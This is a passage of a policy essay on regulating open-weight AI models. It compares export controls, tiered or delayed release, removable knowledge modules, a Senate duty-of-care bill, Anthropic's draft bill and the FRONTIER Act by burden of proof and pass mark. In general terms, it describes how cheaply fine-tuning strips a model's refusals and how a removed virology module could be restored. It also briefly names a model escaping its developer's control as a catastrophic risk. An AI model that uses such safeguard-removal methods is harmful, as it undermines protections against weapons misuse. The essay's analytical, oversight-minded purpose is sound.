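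MacCarthy concedes that his approach does not reach data centres, AI companies or customers outside American jurisdiction, and he considers them the real enforcement problem.

### Where export controls bite

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after a developer publishes weights, export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Two American attempts to control models as exports support this argument.

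In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It excluded weights already published, in keeping with a long-standing exemption for public information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The department later announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

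The second attempt was the June 2026 order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NCUSCR, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. The order took effect almost at once because Anthropic held the weights and could turn the models off. Its legal basis was less secure because, as the Harvard Law Review blog explained, it's unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when somebody abroad types a question and gets an answer.

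Export law can therefore stop an American company from sending unpublished weights abroad, and perhaps from serving foreign users. It can't recall a published file, and Moonshot doesn't export anything from the United States when it publishes its own weights in China. Chip controls might delay the next Chinese model, which would keep a domestic release rule useful for longer. Writers in Lawfare doubt that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. They also reject the argument that the United States must avoid regulating AI at home because China won't regulate it.

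### American releases and an agreement with China

Hedlin proposes almost the opposite response to foreign releases. He thinks the United States should publish more frontier weights, with better safeguards, so that the world has safer models to download. He notes that the country has an estimated 75 percent of the world's computing capacity and a strong lead in safety research. It could develop better ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He wants the government to pay developers to build such models.

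Hedlin expects that Chinese models would still spread if the United States stopped releasing open-weight models, because closed American models can't match the price and flexibility of open ones.

His argument applies better to honest users than to attackers. A hospital in Kenya might well choose a safer American model if it is also good and cheap. An attacker will pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so a well-protected American release doesn't help while a poorly protected Chinese one is just as capable. American research could still help if it found a cheap way to leave virology out of a model without damaging it. Chinese developers might copy the method, particularly if they were worried about the same viruses.

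Moonshot has already shown some willingness to limit its models' hacking ability, though no American law required it to. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced a modest cut to this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

Hedlin's plan depends on safeguards that don't yet exist for leading models, so a strict tamper-resistance requirement would block the releases he wants until those safeguards are developed. But without any requirement, American developers might take government money and publish models no safer than the Chinese ones. He partly addresses this by making the payments conditional on safety criteria.

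Amodei thinks testing has to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. MacCarthy and Hedlin both consider an agreement possible but disagree about what would make it more likely. MacCarthy wants the United States to require every model, foreign or domestic, to meet its safety rules before entering the American market. He argues that exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate. Hedlin argues that if both countries publish frontier weights, both give up something comparable when they accept a common standard, but if only China does, an American proposal looks like an excuse to cripple Chinese companies.

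These positions are compatible up to a point, but a strict American requirement would bring them into conflict. It would strengthen MacCarthy's bargaining position by giving American negotiators a rule to offer in exchange, but it would also keep American frontier weights off the market and so remove the symmetry Hedlin describes.

MacCarthy sees a precedent for cooperation on AI in the two countries' joint police work against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He expects cooperation on AI to last if it stays narrow and technical. The police work is an encouraging sign that the two governments are willing to cooperate, but those crimes don't involve a technology that both regard as the key to military power. The governments had planned to begin AI safety talks in September 2026, the month Xi Jinping visited Washington.

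### Whether it is a ban and whether it helps

Whether a tamper-resistance requirement reduces risk is a separate question from whether it is a ban for the developers it binds. If Amazon filters its training data, passes the test and publishes its next model, the requirement wasn't a ban, but the world may be no safer because an attacker can still download a Chinese model with negligible safeguards. If a law stops an American laboratory from publishing a model seven months ahead of every open rival, the law is a ban for that laboratory, but it may also prevent a great deal of harm in those seven months.

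People on both sides tend to confuse whether the rule reduces risk with whether it amounts to a ban. An opponent who shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro makes the rule futile hasn't shown that no model can pass it. If no model can pass, the rule prohibits release, even if a supporter shows that it would delay a dangerous one.

If the pass mark were based on marginal risk, an equally dangerous foreign release would lift the ban at about the time the ban stopped reducing risk. A pass mark based on training steps or cost would keep blocking American models even after equally dangerous foreign ones were widely available.

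A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of blocking a release depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears abroad. Suppose attackers could use a new open model to cause $20 million of damage a month until defenders fix the flaws it can find, and defenders need 10 months with a closed version to do so. If an American company publishes the model immediately, the damage comes to $200 million. If the law blocks it and an equal foreign model appears after seven months, attackers have three months left and do $60 million of damage. If the foreign model appears after two months, they do $160 million. If it is already out, the law prevents none of this damage.

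If a danger takes 10 years to defend against, as some biological threats might, the same seven-month delay removes only about 6 percent of the exposure. A national rule therefore removes a larger share of the harm from hacking than from other threats, but developers are also least likely to meet a tamper-resistance standard for hacking. The requirement may be most useful in the area where it comes closest to banning open-weight models.

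A seven-month delay reduces the damage only if defenders use the time. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, pointed out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. If hospitals don't install the fixes during the delay, the same damage happens seven months later.

An estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology would help settle whether a national rule lowers the world's risk, since AISI cautions against inferring anything about other abilities from its hacking results. It would also help if investigators recorded which models attackers used in each serious incident. Blocking American releases would look fairly pointless if most were Chinese open models, and much more worthwhile if most were American models with the refusals removed,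 though attackers might switch to other models once the American ones were gone.

A national rule's effect also depends on the response abroad. If Chinese developers began filtering their training data after an American rule took effect, the rule would have done more than its text required. If Hugging Face ever had to take down a popular model, researchers could measure how quickly copies appeared elsewhere and how many people still used them, which would test MacCarthy's argument much better than any comparison with guns.

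## Compromise standards and whether a capable model could meet them

Most proposals for regulating open-weight releases would not require safeguards that survive determined fine-tuning. Some would limit who can download a model or delay its release to everyone. Others would let developers publish unless an official or a judge intervened, and two would reward developers for releasing safer models. A capable open-weight model could satisfy most of these proposals today, largely because they don't require its safeguards to last.

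### Limiting who gets the weights, and when

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety". Anyone could download a low-risk model. If a model crossed a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer would give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank shares its volunteers' medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. A developer with weak evidence of safety could therefore still share its model, but with fewer people.

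The think tank wants government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, because formal standards bodies such as ISO work too slowly. It recommends safety cases, structured arguments that link precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. Until the institutes publish thresholds, nobody can be certain which tier Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs in. A model with strong hacking skills would probably go to the researchers' tier. A developer could already release it that way, since checking credentials doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

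Advocates of open models would say this isn't open release. A startup or hospital that wants to build on the model has no research credentials, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Supporters of a strict requirement worry instead that one careless or dishonest researcher could make the model public. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

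A developer can also release a model in stages. It might give the model to a few testers or host it for a while, watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards and then publish the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the developer could let customers fine-tune the hosted model during this period to see realistic misuse. It would normally accept whatever training data they sent, and the paper suggests that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. That seems optimistic, because someone planning a crime could wait for the weights and use them unmonitored, so an uneventful trial would be better evidence about careless users than about criminals.

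More technical compromises exist, but none looks practical for a leading model yet. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. The user's computer would have to exchange data with the server for every word the model wrote, which would slow the model down. Attackers can also reconstruct small hidden portions of small models fairly easily, and nobody knows how much harder this gets with large ones. A developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current tools can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, around a hundred-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3.

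A fixed delay is much simpler. The developer hosts the model for a set period and then publishes the weights without having to prove anything, so any model can comply. The benefit depends on how capable other open models become during the delay. If open models stayed six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an American company that hosted a frontier model for seven months before publishing it would release the weights about when equally capable foreign open models appeared. The release would then give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

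Advocates of open weights would mainly complain that a seven-month-old model has lost much of its value. Supporters of a strict requirement would object that the delay would end whether or not anyone had fixed the vulnerable software, and that seven months is very little time to prepare for a new virus. A legislature could let a regulator extend the delay when tests reveal a danger. But if the regulator could keep extending it until the developer proved the model safe, the delay would in effect become a tamper-resistance requirement.

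### Publishing a version with less dangerous knowledge

A developer could publish a version of its model that lacks dangerous knowledge and keep the full version on its own servers. GRAM, the method that stores each dangerous subject in a removable module, could produce both from one training run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that four removable subjects, each present or absent, would give a developer 16 versions to choose from. The developer could publish the version without any of the four subjects and let a vaccine laboratory use a hosted version that still had the virology.

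Developers now decide for themselves whether to do this. A law requiring it would have to specify how much fine-tuning the published version must withstand before the missing knowledge comes back, which would reopen the dispute over the pass mark. In biology, a leading model might meet a moderate mark, but nobody has tested one. In hacking, Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests it wouldn't. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them, and it isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in its own products.

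Openness advocates could fairly complain that the people with the best reasons to study viruses would get the worse model, because a vaccine laboratory that can't send its data to another company, for instance, couldn't use the hosted version. Removable modules also create a new security risk. Anyone who stole the virology module or trained a replacement could share it as a fairly small file for others to add to the published model.

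The developer would also have to be less open about its training. *Beyond the Binary* warns that publishing training data alongside the weights can make it easier to retrain a model for harmful purposes. For a filtered model, the most sensitive documents are the ones the developer removed, because an attacker needs them to undo the filtering. Even a detailed description of the filter could help an attacker find them. But outside researchers need some of this information to check whether the filter worked, so the developer would probably have to share it with them privately.

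### A duty of care in the Senate talks

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reported that under the bill, the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

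The bill might divide the burden of proof. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer would have to produce evidence of its own conduct, but it might not need permission to publish. If it couldn't show that it had taken reasonable steps, it would presumably breach the duty. If the government blocked a release, the company would have to go to court, and the judge would need to know which side had to prove its case, especially if the tests were inconclusive.

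A duty of reasonable steps, like the final version of SB 1047, doesn't require safeguards that nobody can defeat. A developer could probably comply if it tested a tampered version of its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found that this version added no serious danger. The developer's case would be much weaker if the tampered version were excellent at hacking. A court would then have to decide whether publishing such a model could ever be reasonable, given how cheaply people can remove refusals.

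The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders couldn't tell how the bill would treat open weights or who would be responsible for modified versions. It would reportedly apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. None of the three publishes the weights of its best model. If the final bill covered only models at that level, Amazon might have had no duty under it when it published Ergo, which was about six months behind.

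Advocates of open models could object that reasonable steps are hard to define in advance, and that a company that had to sue for permission to publish might win only after its model was out of date. Supporters of a strict requirement could object that courts often judge reasonableness partly by what an industry normally does. Open-weight developers don't normally build durable safeguards, so a developer might satisfy the duty without trying to build them.

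### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), to block a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If Commerce lacked the evidence, the developer could go ahead.

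*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. The evaluators could also certify themselves, and a lawyer at the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

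Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. But he agreed that the bar "can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the proposal to emergency orders in workplace and chemical safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that in workplace emergencies a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

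Mowshowitz's approach could work for a hosted model, but nobody can take down published weights. The draft also requires an imminent risk, which is much harder to show for an open-weight model. Suppose Meta plans to publish a model in March, and an evaluator finds in February that a tampered copy could guide a novice through making a virus. Commerce may know of nobody who intends to do this, and Meta's lawyers would argue that any attack is hypothetical and probably years away. If Commerce waits until it has evidence of a plot, thousands of people will already have the weights, and an order against Meta won't get those copies back.

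A judge might decide that publication creates the imminent risk, because the exposure it causes is permanent. But under the reported wording, Commerce couldn't count on that ruling. A legislature could fix this by telling courts to treat the irreversible release of a dangerous model as an imminent harm. Without such a provision, nearly any capable open model could pass, including some that a strict requirement is meant to stop.

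The draft is therefore about as far from a ban as a law that can block releases could be. It also fits American free-speech law relatively well, since the government would have to prove its case to a judge. Openness advocates might still object that mandatory evaluations are costly, especially for developers that give their models away, and that a company selling closed models wrote the rules. Safety advocates have already complained that the draft is too weak. Calvin thinks it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

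Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, explains that the bill sets requirements according to a developer's size. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* lists the same damage and casualty figures as Anthropic's draft, but the bill would require licences for the independent verifiers and give the commerce secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

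An official who can act without first winning in court has a better chance of stopping a release before people download the weights. The FRONTIER Act still requires an imminent risk, though, so it might not stop the hypothetical Meta release either. Open-weight advocates would worry more about misuse of the power, because even a short suspension can ruin the launch of a model that later turns out to be harmless. Safety advocates would point out that an emergency power does not make developers build safeguards that last.

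### How Anthropic's framework would treat open weights

Cimino said the draft bill translates Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much computation, though it fell well short of SB 1047's threshold. But a small laboratory could publish a more dangerous model without being covered. Giving models away makes it harder to reach $500 million in revenue, so the money thresholds may slightly favour open developers.

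The framework offers legislators several ways to block unsafe models, but its rules for developers contain no separate provision for open weights. Under one option, an agency could act if an evaluation found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant catastrophic risk "even taking active safeguards into account". This test is sensible for a hosted model, since its safeguards stay on. For an open-weight model, the result depends on whether refusals that any user can remove count as active safeguards. If they do, the model could pass with its refusals intact. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to judge the tampered model, and the rule would be far stricter for open developers.

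The framework also suggests that in extreme cases an agency could require a company to restrict access to a model it has already deployed. A company could not do this once the weights were public. Nearly all the requirements in a rule for open weights therefore have to apply before release, whereas most of the framework assumes that the developer keeps control afterwards.

### Who answers for modified versions

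The companies that signed the July open letter acknowledged, in the copy that Microsoft hosts, that modified versions of a model are difficult to trace or reverse. SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for most of these versions. Dean Ball, who criticised that bill, has drafted a statute that instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially changes its weights as the developer of the new version.

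Ball's rule would work well for a company that modifies a model and sells it under its own name. That company would be responsible for its changes, and the original developer, such as Meta, would not have to predict what every customer might do. But someone who removes a model's refusals so that it will help him make a weapon won't comply with the rule. If he posts his version anonymously, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

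California's SB 53 is less clear. Its definition of a frontier model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, adds the computing power used in the original training to that used in any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a hospital fine-tuned a very large model for an afternoon, this could mean that the original model's computing power counts toward the hospital's total, making it a frontier developer, or that only the hospital's own computing power counts. The legislature was probably thinking of a company that keeps improving its own models, but the hospital's lawyers would have to consider both readings.

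The FRONTIER Act would also require all frontier developers to publish certain information before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). This would clearly apply to Meta if it updated its own model. Its effect on outsiders who changed a frontier model would depend on whether doing so made them frontier developers.

Anthropic's framework comes closest to mentioning tampering. It would require companies to report any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification of a covered model's weights". This wording covers an intruder who changes the weights on a company's servers, but it fits open weights badly because a licence that lets everyone modify a model arguably authorises the changes. A developer might therefore not have to report a version of its model that appeared online with the refusals removed.

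Better tracing would help enforce any of these rules. Casper and colleagues describe ways to compare two models' weights to find out whether one came from the other. These can show that a dangerous model came from Llama, but not who changed it. Some watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output, disappear when the user switches to different software for generating text.

Regulators could instead divide the responsibility. Before publishing the weights, the original developer would test the changes people were likely to make, including removing the model's refusals. Anyone who published a modified version would be responsible for the abilities they had added. Meta would then not be responsible for a stranger who spent millions of dollars teaching its model virology, though it would still be responsible if someone spent $2.50 removing the model's refusals.

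### Rewards for publishing safer models

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American companies to publish more weights. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection on the condition that any laboratory claiming it release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

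The institute argues that developers rely on Chinese models partly because they can't plan around unpredictable American releases. Under its proposal, a laboratory would have to publish any scheduled model that passed. The proposal wouldn't amount to a ban, because other developers could ignore it and publish whatever they liked. A laboratory could probably meet a moderate pass mark today by choosing an older model, since such a model would add little to what people can already download.

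The reward could also create perverse incentives. Suppose a laboratory wants the antitrust protection but would rather keep its weights private. If it keeps the protection when its model fails the evaluation, it gets everything it wants by failing, so it could lobby for an impossibly strict test and would have no reason to build better safeguards. If it loses the protection when its model fails, it has an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. The evaluators would therefore have to be independent of the laboratories, which might want the test to be either too strict or too lenient.

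Openness advocates could object that closed laboratories would meet the publication schedule by releasing models nobody wants. Supporters of a strict requirement could object that promising to publish regularly pressures evaluators to approve models before anyone knows how to protect them.

Hedlin instead proposes a financial incentive called an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets its criteria. He wants the government to set objective performance and safety standards for frontier open-weight models and pay American laboratories that meet them. It would pay only on delivery and take no ownership stake. He also suggests that government agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to customise or host a model themselves.

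Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars. Suppose it costs a laboratory $3 billion to develop a model, and the laboratory thinks it has a one in four chance of meeting the criteria. If it expects no other income from the model, it needs a payment of at least $12 billion to make the attempt worthwhile. The total could be higher because several laboratories might try and the government might want more than one winner.

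Under Hedlin's proposal, a developer would have to prove that its model meets the criteria only if it wants to be paid. If the model failed, the developer could still publish the weights unless another law prevented it. The proposal therefore can't be a hidden ban, however demanding the criteria are. It could even include a tamper-resistance test that no current model would pass, since it is normal to offer a prize for something nobody has achieved.

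The main safety objection is that money won't stop a reckless developer that doesn't need it. Advocates of openness should find the plan more attractive, but they might worry that a few large companies would collect most of the money, or that officials would use safety criteria to influence what models say. Developers would also design their models to pass the published test, so the government would get better value if it withheld part of the payment until outsiders had attacked the model for several months.

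### A requirement that waits for a working method

A legislature could write a tamper-resistance requirement now but delay its effect until somebody had shown that a method could meet it. Developers could publish models as they do today until, for example, a government laboratory confirmed that a model had passed. After that, every covered developer would have to show that its model met the same standard or keep the weights private. This would answer much of the complaint that the requirement is impossible to meet, because it would apply only after at least one model had met it. The FDA's decision on OxyContin followed roughly this pattern, since a harder pill was already on sale.

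The law would need to define what counts as successful tamper resistance. A method that worked on a model with a billion parameters shouldn't trigger a rule for models a thousand times larger. Neither should a method like SpecDef, which resists harmful fine-tuning by blocking useful fine-tuning as well. A sensible trigger would require a model near the frontier to resist tampering while keeping most of its general ability and still allowing useful fine-tuning, such as a hospital teaching it a letter format. Each danger would also have its own trigger, so the requirement might apply to biology first and not reach hacking for many years, if ever.

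The strongest safety objection is that this rewards slow research. An open-weight developer that found a working method would bring a costly rule into force against itself, so it might prefer not to look. This is only partly right, because much of the research comes from people who wouldn't have to comply, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute and at Anthropic, which doesn't publish its weights. But only a few companies can afford to test a method on a near-frontier model. If the trigger required such a test, and those companies all published open weights, they could delay the rule by not running it.

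A company that owned the only working method might have the opposite incentive, because it could trigger the requirement and keep its rivals' models off the market, much as Purdue benefited from the OxyContin decision. Openness advocates would reasonably worry about this. The government could reduce both problems by paying for the large test and requiring the winner to license its method cheaply. Hedlin's payments would also help, because a developer that found a method would gain billions of dollars instead of only a new legal duty.

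A deadline would be a worse remedy. If the requirement took effect after three years whether or not anyone had found a way to meet it, developers would have a reason to hurry, but the rule would become a ban if they failed.

Even a well-designed trigger leaves a period in which developers can publish dangerous models with weak safeguards. Supporters of a strict requirement think caution matters most during that period, and nobody could recall those models once the rule took effect. A legislature could create a temporary power to block releases in that period that would add a serious new danger. That power would still ban some releases, but far fewer than a strict requirement would.

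### The proposals compared

The table describes how each proposal would apply to a capable open-weight model in December 2026. Where a proposal sets no pass mark, the feasibility judgement is based on a moderate one.

| Proposal | Burden of proof | Pass mark | Could a capable open model meet it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of release (*Beyond the Binary*) | developer | credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks; thresholds not yet set | full release only if the model is low-risk; release to verified researchers, yes |
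| Fixed delay before publication | nobody | none | yes, by waiting |
| Version without dangerous knowledge | developer, if a law required it | not set; probably the cost of restoring the knowledge | perhaps for biology, though untested on leading models; unlikely for hacking |
| Duty of care (Senate talks) | developer for its own conduct; unsettled for blocked releases | reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | probably, unless the tampered model is seriously dangerous |
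| FRONTIER Act's emergency power | commerce secretary | no imminent catastrophic risk | yes, in nearly all cases |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, in court | no foreseeable and imminent risk above the damage or casualty figures | yes, in nearly all cases |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases (Manhattan Institute) | developer, to keep its side of the bargain | independent risk evaluation | probably, with an older model |
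| Purchase commitment (Hedlin) | developer, to be paid | performance and safety criteria not yet set | depends on the criteria, but failure doesn't prevent release |
| Requirement that waits for a method | developer, once the rule takes effect | a stated mark that at least one model has met | yes, because the rule wouldn't yet apply |

Under the proposals that a capable model could easily meet, the public would not learn how long the model's safeguards last. A legislature could fix that in any of them at fairly low cost by requiring developers to let outsiders attack a model before release and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. Even Brooks, who opposes a pass mark, could accept outside evaluations. The results would also show whether safeguards were improving, which a legislature would need to know before choosing a pass mark.
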